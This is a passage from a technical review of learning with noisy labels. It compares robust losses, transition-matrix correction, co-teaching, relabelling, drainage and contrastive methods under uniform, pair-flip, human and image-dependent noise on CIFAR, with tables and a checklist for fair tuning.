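On CIFAR-100 with the cosine schedule, Lemire Paquin and colleagues selected a weight decay of 0.001 for CE, GCE and the unhinged loss, but 0.00001 for NCE+RCE and NCE+AGCE. A single shared value would suit some of these losses better than others. If it is too low for CE, the model will memorise wrong labels, which lowers CE's accuracy and exaggerates the robust losses' leads, especially under uniform noise. If it is too high for a loss that learns slowly, underfitting may hide that loss's robustness in both tests.

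The selected values are also the largest and smallest in the search range, so the best values may lie outside it. The number of settings tried also affects the result. The search included five values of weight decay and five of α, so if the researchers tried every combination, they tested α-MAE with 25 settings at 80% uniform noise and CE with only five.

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave every loss the same tuning budget. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much a strong baseline can change the comparison. The rows below CE give each loss's accuracy minus CE's:

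| Loss | Hu and Ma, uniform 40% | Hu and Ma, class-dep. 40% | Englesson and Azizpour, uniform 40% | Englesson and Azizpour, class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE (accuracy) | 58.1% | 73.6% | 87.7% | 87.1% |
| GCE | +24.2 | −0.8 | +5.1 | −0.1 |
| SCE | +21.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 | −2.1 |

In Englesson and Azizpour's tuned results, GCE's lead over CE under uniform noise is almost 80% smaller, and the two losses still tie under class-dependent noise. They also used a larger network, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Still, their CE result is 30 points above what a memorising network would score, so CE doesn't have to memorise most of the wrong labels.

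### Clean or noisy validation labels

Someone with a noisy dataset may have no clean labels for choosing settings. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that many CIFAR-10 experiments were nevertheless tuned on 10,000 clean examples. It argues from theory that even a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

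The argument works well for uniform noise. If A is a network's accuracy on true labels, its expected accuracy on noisy labels is

η/(K − 1) + label margin × A

A more accurate network therefore also has a higher expected score on noisy labels. Under a pair flip, the score also depends on B, the share of pictures that the network assigns to the class that receives the flipped labels:

(1 − η) × A + η × B

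Suppose one network classifies 65% of pictures correctly and assigns 5% to the next class in the CIFAR-100 ring, while another classifies 55% correctly and assigns 35% to the next class.

| Validation labels | Network with 65% accuracy | Network with 55% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 55% |
| 40% uniform noise | 39% | 33% |
| 40% pair flip | 41% | 47% |

The pair flip reverses the order, because the worse network scores higher for having learned the flip. A perfect classifier would still come first, at 60%, but that doesn't help in choosing between two imperfect ones. Noisy validation labels can therefore favour losses that let the network learn the flip, but only under class-dependent noise.

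Heavy uniform noise also shrinks the differences between settings when they are scored on noisy validation labels. At an 80% noise rate on 100 classes, a five-point difference in true accuracy becomes about one point. With 5,000 validation images and a true accuracy of 30%, each score has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so the worse of two similar settings can easily score higher by chance.

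Clean validation labels avoid both problems but give the experimenter information that a user may not have. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023), which studies methods that use extra information during training, found that most methods did better when clean labels guided tuning and early stopping. Losses with more settings to tune probably benefit most from clean validation labels.

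### Which epoch and how many runs

Reporting the best epoch instead of the last usually helps CE most under uniform noise. In Baygorrea and Gomes' MNIST experiment with 40% uniform noise, CE's best accuracy was about 30 points above its final accuracy. A robust loss can improve much more on CE's final accuracy than on its best, which leaves little room for improvement. Stopping early may help less under a pair flip, because the network starts to learn the flip in the first epoch.

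Reporting the best test accuracy from any epoch favors losses whose accuracy fluctuates, since the highest of 200 scores is partly luck. Accuracy at the last epoch is a fairer default, but it depends on the schedule and the length of training. Choosing an epoch by validation accuracy has the same weaknesses under noise as choosing settings that way.

The number of runs needed depends on the test. In Hu and Ma's CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard deviation of NCE+AGCE was 5.0 points under 80% uniform noise but 0.7 under 40% class-dependent noise. Three runs give a standard error of 2.9 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Reducing the standard error under uniform noise to one point would take about 25 runs.

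Reporting only the best run favours unstable losses. For one CIFAR-10 analysis, *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* used the best of five runs because a bad random start could greatly lower accuracy. That is reasonable for studying how successful training works, but it hides the risk of a bad start from someone choosing a loss to use.

### One setting for both tests, or one for each?

*Learning under Temporal Label Noise* (2024), which studies labels whose error rates change over time, notes that the best settings may depend on the method, the dataset, and the type and amount of noise. For fairness, it uses the same settings throughout and changes only the batch size between datasets. Sharing settings is simple, but no setting is equally good for every loss, and one chosen under a particular type of noise favours the losses that happen to work well with that setting.

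*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) instead lists separate settings for each type of noise. For CIFAR-10 at a 20% noise rate, the learning rate is 20 times higher for a pair flip than for uniform noise, and the weight decay is 200 times lower. These settings are fine for comparing methods within one test, but a difference in results between the two tests could come from the settings as well as from the noise.

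Tuning for a particular type of noise also assumes that the user knows what kind of mistakes the labels contain. It is more realistic to tune separately on each noisy dataset, using its own validation labels. This requires no knowledge of the noise, although a pair flip can mislead it. *crowd-hpo* (Herde, Lührs and Huseljic, 2025) tested ways to choose settings from noisy validation labels alone, for data labelled by crowdworkers, and found them effective. These results are encouraging, but crowdworkers' errors may be less concentrated than those from a 40% pair flip.

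Another option is to check some validation labels by hand. With 1,000 clean validation images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to catch the ten-point mistake in the example above, but not to reliably detect a gain of two points.

For research, it is most informative to tune every loss twice, once under each type of noise, and to report both versions in both tests. The results with matching noise show how well the loss can perform, and the others show how it performs when a user tunes for the wrong type of noise. A loss that beats CE only when the noise matches is useful to far fewer people than one that beats it in both cases.

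### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Create the noisy label files before tuning, and don't use the test images to choose settings, schedules or epochs.
2. Give every loss, including CE, the same number of tuning trials. Include the learning rate and weight decay, and widen the search if the best value is at the edge of the range.
3. Train with at least two schedules, such as cosine and a late step. Change only the schedule in one set of runs, then retune in another.
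4. Tune under both uniform and class-dependent noise, and report each version in both tests.
5. State how many validation labels there were and whether they were clean. If they were noisy, measure afterwards how much accuracy clean labels would have added.
6. Report the last epoch for every loss, and give any validation-selected epoch in a separate column.
7. Use at least five runs with the same seeds for every loss, and add more where the spread is large. Include the failed runs.
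8. Publish the complete settings for every result, including any rescaling or normalisation of the scores.

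## What the two tests show about methods other than robust losses

A robust loss changes how strongly each label affects training. Other methods try to undo the corruption, leave out mislabelled images, correct the wrong labels or stop the network from memorising them. Each relies on an assumption about the errors, and that assumption usually fits uniform noise better than a pair flip.

### Correcting the loss with a transition matrix

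An experimenter who knows the transition matrix T can build it into the training. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, describe two ways to do so, called backward and forward correction. Suppose there are three classes, 40% of bears and leopards trade labels, and wolves keep theirs:

| True class | "bear" | "leopard" | "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|
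| bear | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| leopard | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| wolf | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A network gives a picture of a bear a probability of 0.5 for "bear", 0.25 for "leopard" and 0.25 for a third class. The cross-entropy loss is 0.693 if the picture is labeled "bear" and 1.386 if it is labeled "leopard".

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T, whose top row is 3, −2 and 0:

corrected loss for "bear" = 3 × 0.693 − 2 × 1.386 = −0.693

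corrected loss for "leopard" = 3 × 1.386 − 2 × 0.693 = 2.772

Bears carry these labels 60% and 40% of the time, so the average is 0.693, which equals the loss for the true label. The two are equal for any prediction and any loss function.

Forward correction instead multiplies the prediction by T to forecast the noisy label. The forecast for "bear" is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40, and for "leopard" it is 0.35. Training then applies CE to the forecast. If the network gives "bear" a probability of 1, the forecast is 0.6 for "bear" and 0.4 for "leopard", which matches the label shares. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability of "bear" is 1, compared with 0.6 for ordinary CE.

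Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction, because only its best prediction is the same as with clean labels. It still did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments. One reason is that the entries of the inverse matrix used in backward correction grow as the label margin shrinks. When two classes trade 45% of their labels, the 3 and −2 become 5.5 and −4.5, whereas 40% uniform noise on 100 classes gives only 1.67 and −0.007. The negative terms also let the backward-corrected loss fall without limit. *SIGUA* (2018) points out that a flexible network can reach a negative training loss this way and overfit.

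### What a wrong matrix does

Correcting for uniform noise requires estimating only the noise rate, while class-dependent noise on 100 classes can require estimating 9,900 numbers. Patrini and colleagues estimate them by training an ordinary network on the noisy labels and finding a "perfect example" of each class, a picture that certainly belongs to it. The network's probabilities for that picture become the class's row of the noise matrix T. This assumes that the network has learned how often each label is given to pictures of that class. If it has memorised the labels instead, its probabilities are close to 0 and 1, and the estimated matrix corrects very little.

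In the three-class example, the actual rate at which bears and leopards trade labels is 40%. The ideal prediction for a bear depends on the rate in the matrix:

| Rate in the matrix | Ideal probability of "bear" |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary CE) | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 45% | 1 |
| 55% | 0 |

An estimate of the noise rate that is too low corrects only part of the noise. A slightly high estimate does no harm, but an estimate above 50% swaps the two labels.

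A matrix with the right noise rate can still have the wrong structure. If the experimenter assumes 40% uniform noise on 100 classes but the noise is a 40% pair flip, the ideal probability of the true class is 0.60, the same as without correction. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, used a uniform matrix for every kind of noise. On CIFAR-100, forward correction raised CE's accuracy from 35.3% to 43.7% under 40% uniform noise. Under 40% class-dependent noise, which moved labels at random within each superclass, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 41.4%.

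*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reports the most dramatic failure. With a matrix estimated on MNIST under a 45% pair flip, forward correction scored 0.24%. Guessing would have scored about 10%, so the network must have been systematically wrong. A likely cause is that the "perfect examples" of each digit were mislabelled images of the digit before it. Every row of the matrix would then describe the wrong digit, and the network would learn to label almost every image as the next digit. Under 20% uniform noise, the same method scored 98.8%, the best of the seven methods compared.

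### Training only on low-loss examples

Selection methods don't need a matrix. They train on images with a low loss, because networks usually learn shared patterns before they memorise wrong labels. Co-teaching, Han and colleagues' own method, trains two networks with different starting weights:

1. Both networks calculate their loss on every image in a batch.
2. Each selects the images on which its own loss is lowest.
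3. Each updates its weights using the images that the other selected.
4. The share of images they discard rises from zero to the noise rate over the first ten epochs.

The exchange matters because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes. Two networks make somewhat different mistakes, so each can partly filter out the other's.

The method relies on wrong labels having higher losses than correct ones. Suppose that, after a few epochs, the network gives a bear picture a probability of 0.6 for "bear", 0.3 for "leopard" and 0.1 for the other 98 classes together. Its CE is 0.5 for the label "bear", 1.2 for "leopard" and about 6.9 for a random other label. The random label is easy to spot. But the network might give a correctly labelled bear in an unusual pose a probability of only 0.2 for "bear", which is a loss of 1.6. Selection would discard this picture before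 the bear labelled "leopard".

Han and colleagues averaged test accuracy on MNIST over the last ten epochs:

| Method | Uniform 20% | Uniform 50% | Pair flip 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.1% | 66.1% | 56.5% |
| Forward correction, estimated matrix | 98.8% | 79.6% | 0.2% |
| Bootstrap (relabelling) | 94.4% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| MentorNet (selection without an exchange) | 96.7% | 90.1% | 80.9% |
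| Co-teaching | 97.3% | 91.3% | 87.6% |

Selection still worked under the pair flip here. Co-teaching beat ordinary training by 31 points, compared with 25 under 50% uniform noise. Its lead over MentorNet was also larger under the pair flip (6.8 points, compared with 1.3), so exchanging selections seems to help most when errors are concentrated. However, MNIST is an easy test. A pair flip there labels some 3s as "4", and the two digits look quite different, so many wrong labels probably still had high losses. Flipping labels in a ring within each CIFAR-100 superclass would be a harder test of the assumption that wrong labels have high losses.

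Han and colleagues also measure label precision, the share of selected images whose labels are correct. When 45% of labels are pair-flipped, selecting images at random gives a precision of 55%. A method whose precision stays near 55% isn't detecting the flips, whatever its test accuracy.

### Relabelling with the network's own guesses

A method can change the labels of suspicious images instead of discarding the images. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls this label refurbishment and describes the new label as a weighted mixture of the noisy label and the network's prediction. Bootstrap is an early example. Han and colleagues tested a version that uses only the network's most probable class as the prediction, however low its probability.

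This helps when the network's guess is right and does harm when it is wrong. Imagine that the network classifies a group of bears as leopards, and let v be the weight on its guess. Averaged over the group, "leopard" then has a share of v + (1 − v) × its share of the noisy labels. "Bear" has only (1 − v) × its own share. The wrong class takes the lead when

v > label margin / (1 + label margin)

The network trains on labels that mostly agree with its mistake once the weight exceeds 0.37 for 40% uniform noise on 100 classes, or 0.17 for a 40% pair flip. This makes the network more confident and harder to correct.

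Semi-supervised methods such as DivideMix split the images by loss, keep the labels that look correct and replace the others with the network's guesses. A pair flip can cause errors in both selection and relabelling. Bears labelled "leopard" may pass as correctly labelled leopards, and a network trained on them may then guess "leopard" for the remaining bears. Once the network has fitted many of the flipped labels, the loss no longer separates correct labels from wrong ones.

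The measured effect is smaller than this mechanism suggests. In Han and colleagues' experiments, Bootstrap beat ordinary training by 1.5 points under 50% uniform noise and by 0.7 under the pair flip. In Toner and Storkey's CIFAR-100 experiments at a 40% noise rate, it gained 2.4 points under uniform noise and 0.8 under class-dependent noise. Bootstrap therefore helped slightly less when errors were concentrated, but it did no harm. Because it is a simple relabelling method, these results don't show how a full semi-supervised method would perform.

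### Keeping the training loss above a floor

A very low training loss on noisy labels is a sign of memorisation. Imagine a network that knows every picture's true class and the transition matrix but has never seen the labels. Its best prediction is the label shares w, and its average CE is their entropy:

floor = −[w(1)·log w(1) + … + w(K)·log w(K)]

On a large dataset, a network can go noticeably below this floor only by memorising. The formula assumes separable classes, meaning that every picture clearly belongs to one class. Ambiguous pictures would raise the floor.

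For 80% uniform noise on 100 classes, the true label has a share of 0.2 and each of the 99 others has 0.8/99:

−0.2·log 0.2 − 0.8·log(0.8/99) = 0.32 + 3.85 ≈ 4.18

For a 40% pair flip, the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss is −0.6·log 0.6 − 0.4·log 0.4 = 0.67 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms). Giving every class an equal probability gives a cross-entropy loss of 4.61 nats, so under 80% uniform noise even a perfect classifier improves on guessing by only 0.43 nats.

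Forward correction doesn't stop a network's loss from going below the floor. In the three-class example, a network that memorises the labels of bears and leopards has a corrected loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51 on them, below the 0.67 it should have. Toner and Storkey therefore impose the floor directly. They replace the average loss of each batch with its distance from a bound B, so that training proceeds as usual while the loss is above B, but the updates raise the loss if it falls below B.

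They prove that, for a given noise rate, uniform noise has the highest floor and a pair flip the lowest. Their B assumes uniform noise, so only the rate is needed to calculate it. At a 40% rate on 100 classes, B is 2.51 for CE. These are their CIFAR-100 results:

| Loss | Uniform 40% | Uniform 40%, with B | Class-dep. 40% | Class-dep. 40%, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 35.3% | 39.9% | 42.4% | 34.7% |
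| Forward-corrected CE, uniform matrix | 43.7% | 50.2% | 41.4% | 43.8% |
| GCE, q = 0.4 | 44.9% | 50.3% | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| SCE | 38.7% | 47.1% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| CE with a prior | 43.5% | 54.3% | 46.5% | 53.0% |

With CE, the bound adds 4.6 points under uniform noise but subtracts 7.7 under class-dependent noise. It hurts there because B stops the network well above the true floor, the lowest loss it can reach without memorising. If the four other classes in a superclass share the errors equally, that floor is 1.23 nats, about half of B. The bound helps more when B is closer to the true floor. It adds 2.4 points for forward-corrected CE, where the floor is 68% of B, and 7.1 points for GCE, where the floor is 84% of B.

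Under a pair flip, CE's true floor would be only 27% of B, so the damage could well be greater. Choosing B separately for each test can limit this damage. Toner and Storkey tried values of B near the calculated one and raised bounded CE's accuracy to 45.9% under class-dependent noise, though they judged the values by clean test accuracy.

The last row of the table shows that a wrong assumption about the noise doesn't always reduce accuracy. Its prior pulls the network's probabilities, sorted by size, towards the pattern of uniform noise, which is 0.6 for one class and 0.004 for each of the others. With B, this loss has the highest accuracy in both tests, although both additions assume uniform noise.

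### Drainage: an output for disputed pictures

Taha and colleagues add an extra output to the network, the drainage node, which can absorb probability when a picture's class is in doubt. Their loss is

log[1 + α·(1 − p(y))/p(y) + β·p(wrong)/p(drain)]

where p(wrong) is the total probability of all the classes other than the label. Moving probability from those classes to the drainage node lowers the loss, so the network can express doubt without favouring a wrong class. At test time, the experimenter ignores the extra output and picks the most likely class.

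With the CIFAR-100 settings of α = 0.1 and β = 10, the ideal prediction for bears after a 40% pair flip gives about 0.81 to the drainage node, 0.14 to "bear" and 0.05 to "leopard". When the drainage node is removed and the class probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, "bear" gets 0.74, compared with 0.60 under CE. Under 40% uniform noise, "bear" gets only about 0.63, so the formula protects more against concentrated errors than against scattered ones.

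Taha and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 with the ring within superclasses are strong:

| Loss | No noise | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 30% | Class-dep. 40% | Class-dep. 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 70.1% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 41.6% | 34.8% |
| GCE | 64.8% | 63.3% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 42.7% |
| ANL-CE | 70.2% | 66.1% | 59.9% | 46.0% | 37.6% |
| Drainage | 73.3% | 70.0% | 67.9% | 61.6% | 52.7% |

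They report no results for uniform noise, so it is unknown whether drainage would keep its lead there. The comparison also somewhat favours drainage, because they tuned it on 40% class-dependent noise and gave it a learning rate ten times lower on CIFAR-100, while the other losses kept their published parameters.

GCE's score is another reason for caution, because GCE beats CE by 13 points at a 40% noise rate, whereas the two tied in Hu and Ma's experiments. GCE also reached 54.4% when Taha and colleagues changed the type of weight penalty, so the choice of penalty alone doesn't explain the difference.

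### Contrastive losses

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to place images with the same label close together and images with different labels further apart. A simple classifier then learns to assign classes from these positions. Wrong labels harm training by pulling together images of different classes.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, extend the theorem for symmetric losses to this setting. For uniform noise and classes of equal size, they prove that

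noisy risk = margin² × clean risk + (1 − margin²) × random-pair risk

The random-pair risk is the average loss when the images that the network should pull together are chosen at random. If this risk is constant, the loss is noise-tolerant. The risk is not constant for InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss, so Cui and colleagues add a second term that makes the total constant in the limit of many comparison images. They call the combined loss SymNCE. The second term pulls an image only towards the most similar image with the same label, which is likely to belong to the same true class.

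Their theorem for class-dependent noise requires every pair of different classes to share labels equally often. A pair flip violates this. When 40% of labels flip to the next class in the ring, a random bear and a random leopard share a label with probability 0.24, while a bear and a truck never do. Two bears share a label with probability 0.52, only about twice the probability for a bear and a leopard. Under 40% uniform noise, two bears share a label 56 times as often as a bear and an image of any other class.

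| CIFAR-100 | No noise | Uniform 40% | Uniform 80% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 64.4% | 37.3% | 15.1% | 49.2% | 36.3% |
| GCE | 58.5% | 47.3% | 20.3% | 53.8% | 34.6% |
| SupCon (uses InfoNCE) | 68.1% | 53.0% | 25.4% | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| RINCE | 44.4% | 42.3% | 39.0% | 42.5% | 32.7% |
| SymNCE | 70.3% | 55.7% | 39.1% | 67.2% | 56.5% |

RINCE, an earlier robust contrastive loss, follows the same pattern at a 40% noise rate, beating cross-entropy (CE) by 5.0 points under uniform noise but trailing it by 3.6 under class-dependent noise. Its accuracy barely falls under uniform noise, but it is already 20 points below CE on clean labels, so much of that stability reflects underfitting.

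SymNCE beats CE by 18 points under 40% uniform noise and by 20 under 40% class-dependent noise. SupCon, a contrastive method with no protection against noise, beats CE by 16 and 19 points, so most of SymNCE's lead comes from contrastive training. The robust term adds 13.8 points under 80% uniform noise but only 1.2 under 40% class-dependent noise. Cui and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the smaller gain could be due to chance.

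The Tiny-ImageNet tests used only uniform noise. At a 40% noise rate, SymNCE scored 46.1%, GCE 28.2% and CE 26.8%. GCE's lead over CE was much smaller than on CIFAR-100, which fits the expectation that GCE learns more slowly with 200 classes.

### Which test exposes which weakness

| Method | What it assumes | Most revealing test | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | T is correct and easy to invert | Pair flip near 50% | Negative training loss |
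| Forward correction | T is correct | Class-dependent noise with an estimated T | Most errors go to one class, or accuracy falls below chance |
| Low-loss selection | Wrong labels have higher losses | Pair flip between similar classes | Label precision close to that of random selection |
| Relabelling and semi-supervised methods | Confident guesses are mostly right | Pair flip at 40% | New labels move towards the flipped class |
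| Floor calculated from the noise rate | Errors are uniform | Pair flip, with CE as the loss | Training loss stays at the floor while the network misfits many correct labels |
| Drainage | Doubtful pictures can go to the extra output | Uniform noise at 40% to 80%, still to be run | The extra output also absorbs clear, correctly labelled pictures |
| Robust contrastive loss | Mismatched pairs are spread evenly over the classes | Pair flip within superclasses | Images of the confused classes overlap |

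## Checking the result against human and image-dependent labelling errors

Human labelling errors don't exactly match either uniform or class-dependent noise, so it's unclear which test better predicts how a loss will perform on them. At a 40% noise rate, NCE+AUL beat CE under uniform noise but did worse than CE under class-dependent noise. Hu and Ma also trained models with both losses on human labels for CIFAR-100, 40.2% of which are wrong. NCE+AUL scored 53.4% and CE 49.7%, so the uniform test correctly predicted which loss would do better.

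### How people relabelled the images

The human labels come from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022), by Wei, Zhu and colleagues. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. The test images kept their original labels.

CIFAR-10N has several versions, all built from the labels that three workers gave each image. The "Random" versions use one worker's label per image and contain about 18% errors. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote and contains 9.0% errors. "Worst" uses a wrong label whenever any worker gave one, and contains 40.2% errors.

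For CIFAR-100N, only one worker labelled each image. Workers chose one of 20 superclasses and then a class within it, with an example picture of every class. Their labels differ from the originals for 40.2% of the images, but not all of these differences are mistakes. For example, some pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The original label is usually "flatfish", while the workers tended to choose "man".

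The human transition matrix looks like a mixture of the two artificial ones. When people mislabel images from a class, they mostly choose a few similar classes, and the remaining errors are spread across many others.

| CIFAR-100 labels | Uniform 40% | Ring 40% | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that leave the superclass | 96% | none | 64% |
| Main wrong labels per class | none stands out | 1 | usually fewer than 4 |
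| Labels per class | about 500 | about 500 | from about 200 ("streetcar") to over 750 ("man") |

*The human column uses slightly different superclasses, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues redrew for the workers*

If a class lost 40% of its labels equally to three others, its label margin would be 0.47, between the margins of a 20% and a 30% pair flip. Human errors are spread less evenly. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong, so the margin is negative and the noise-tolerance theorems don't apply.

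Wei, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the errors depend on the picture. They used a trained network to sort the images of each class into five groups of similar images, then compared how often each label appeared in each group. Under class-dependent noise, the groups would differ only by chance. The groups differed much more with human labels than with artificial labels drawn from the same matrix. On CIFAR-100N, the difference was statistically significant for about 50 of the 100 classes. Class-dependent noise may describe the other classes well enough, but with 500 images per class, the test could easily miss a weak effect.

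### Which test ranks the losses better

Rank correlations between the artificial tests and CIFAR-100N favour uniform noise:

| Experiment | Losses | Uniform 40% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ma | 15 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 6 | 0.89 | 0.71 | −0.09 |

In Hu and Ma's results, all the correlations are high because the losses' scores vary so widely, from 22.8% for NCE to about 60% for BEF and BQF. NCE+AUL accounts for most of the difference between the columns. Without it, the correlation for 40% class-dependent noise rises from 0.94 to 0.99.

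The comparison of six losses by Lemire Paquin and colleagues gives a sharper contrast but uses very little data. α-MAE came first on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, with 59.4%, and first under 40% uniform noise, but fifth under 40% class-dependent noise. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six losses would match the ranking on human labels as closely as the ranking under uniform noise did, so that agreement is unlikely to be luck. However, ANL-CE and SGCE scored 56.4% and 56.3% on the human labels, and another set of runs could easily swap them. The comparison also leaves out CE and GCE, so it can't show whether a loss that does worse than CE in one test beats it on human errors.

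The size of the gains tells a different story. Here are Hu and Ma's results on human labels, with each loss's lead over CE in the artificial tests for comparison:

| Loss | Accuracy, human labels | Lead over CE, human | Uniform 40% | Class-dep. 20% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 49.7% | – | – | – | – |
| GCE | 51.6% | +1.9 | +17.5 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| NCE+AUL | 53.4% | +3.7 | +16.7 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
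| NCE+RCE | 55.1% | +5.4 | +18.1 | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| ANL-CE | 56.8% | +7.1 | +21.8 | +7.6 | +3.7 |
| JAL-CE | 59.3% | +9.7 | +24.3 | +9.2 | +14.9 |
| BQF | 59.8% | +10.1 | +24.6 | +10.5 | +18.5 |

Under uniform noise, the losses rank in nearly the same order as under human labelling errors, but every lead is larger, by a factor of more than two for BQF and nine for GCE. Results under 20% class-dependent noise are within a point of the human results for every loss except NCE+AUL, even though only half as many labels are wrong. The two kinds of noise have similar label margins, which may explain the close match. A 40% pair flip is probably too concentrated to represent these human errors.

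The human labels also harm CE less, which leaves less room for improvement. CE scored seven points above its memorising yardstick on them, but slightly below it under both kinds of artificial noise at 40%. Part of the difference may arise because people often confuse classes that a network confuses even after clean training, so some of their errors fall where the network would have been wrong anyway.

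NCE+AUL's win also depends on the baseline. Wei, Zhu and colleagues trained CE on the same human labels for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold halfway through, and reached 55.5%, which is higher than Hu and Ma's scores for GCE, NCE+AUL and NCE+RCE. GCE also improved with this training, to 56.7%, and still led CE by 1.2 points. NCE+AUL might improve as well, but neither paper tested it this way.

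### The same matrix with different pictures

Wei, Zhu and colleagues drew artificial labels from the human transition matrix to separate its effect from that of the pictures. The human-labelled and artificially labelled training sets then had nearly the same number of each kind of error and differed mainly in which pictures were mislabelled.

| Method | CIFAR-10N Worst, artificial | CIFAR-10N Worst, human | CIFAR-100N, artificial | CIFAR-100N, human |
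|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 86.7% | 77.7% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| GCE | 87.1% | 80.7% | 57.2% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 83.8% | 59.6% | 60.4% |

On CIFAR-10, CE scored nine points lower with human labelling errors than with artificial ones generated from the same matrix. Co-teaching trailed CE by about one point on the artificial labels but led it by six on the human ones. Across the 18 methods with scores on both label sets, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on CIFAR-100. Chance explains part of the low CIFAR-10 correlation, because 14 of the 18 methods score within about two points of each other on the artificial labels.

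The "Worst" labels probably exaggerate the effect, since a picture gets a wrong label if even one of three people mislabelled it. But CE also lost six points on one of the "Random" versions, where only 17% of labels are wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, and they found that networks memorise these errors more easily than artificial ones. An artificial test can therefore have exactly the right transition matrix and still rank methods badly.

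### Generating errors that depend on the picture

Image-dependent noise tries to close this gap without paying anyone. Some generators make errors more likely near the boundary between two classes. Others give different error rates to different groups of pictures, or link the errors to parts of a picture. A simple generator could work as follows:

1. Give each image its own probability of an error, drawn at random around the intended noise rate.
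2. Multiply its pixel values by a table of random weights for its true class, to get a score for each wrong label.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax and use them to draw the wrong label.

Two pictures of bears would then have different chances of an error and tend to get different wrong labels.

Hu and Ma used a generator that takes both the picture and its true class into account. On CIFAR-100 at a 40% rate, its results look very much like those for uniform noise:

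| Loss | Image-dependent 40% | Uniform 40% | Class-dep. 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | 41.9% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| GCE | 58.0% | 57.5% | 41.9% |
| NCE+AUL | 53.1% | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| NCE+RCE | 57.3% | 58.1% | 42.1% |
| JAL-CE | 63.6% | 64.4% | 56.7% |

Over 15 losses, the image-dependent scores differ from the uniform ones by 0.8 points on average and from the class-dependent ones by 8.1. At this noise rate, the generator apparently spreads each class's errors over many labels, as random weights would, since they don't favour classes that look alike. A high score under image-dependent noise therefore adds little evidence for a loss that already does well under uniform noise. The two kinds of noise are not equivalent, however, since at a 60% rate GCE, NCE+AUL and NCE+RCE scored four to six points lower under image-dependent noise than under uniform noise.

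The generated image-dependent noise also doesn't imitate human errors well. GCE led CE by 16 points under the generated noise but by only 1.9 on CIFAR-100N. Noise that depends on the image is still unrealistic if the dependence has little to do with what people find confusing.

### Flips towards classes that look alike

In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) built image-dependent noise from visual similarity instead. They converted each CIFAR image into a hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike, and averaged the codes in each class to find its centre. A spread parameter, s, sets how many neighbouring classes can receive the errors. For class-dependent noise, labels flip to the s classes whose centres are nearest to the true class's centre. For image-dependent noise, the flips depend on the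 distances from the image's code to the s nearest centres. The codes don't come from a trained network, so the errors don't depend on what a classifier has learned.

They tested four methods: SCE, Co-teaching, CleanLab, which removes suspicious examples, and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These are the averages of the four methods on CIFAR-10:

| Type of flip | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
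|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-dependent, s = 1 | 88.1% | 71.6% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Image-dependent, s = 1 | 87.9% | 74.3% | 31.6% | 16.1% |
| Class-dependent, s = 2 | 88.5% | 81.7% | 55.9% | 6.9% |
| Image-dependent, s = 2 | 88.3% | 77.0% | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| Class-dependent, s = 5 | 88.8% | 81.8% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Image-dependent, s = 5 | 88.4% | 80.7% | 62.5% | 21.3% |

When class-dependent noise flips labels to a single neighbouring class (a pair flip), accuracy collapses between 40% and 60% noise. This fits the 50% limit for pair flips, which Oyen and colleagues also derive. At 80% noise, accuracy falls below the 10% expected from guessing, because the networks have learned to predict the neighbouring class instead of the correct one.

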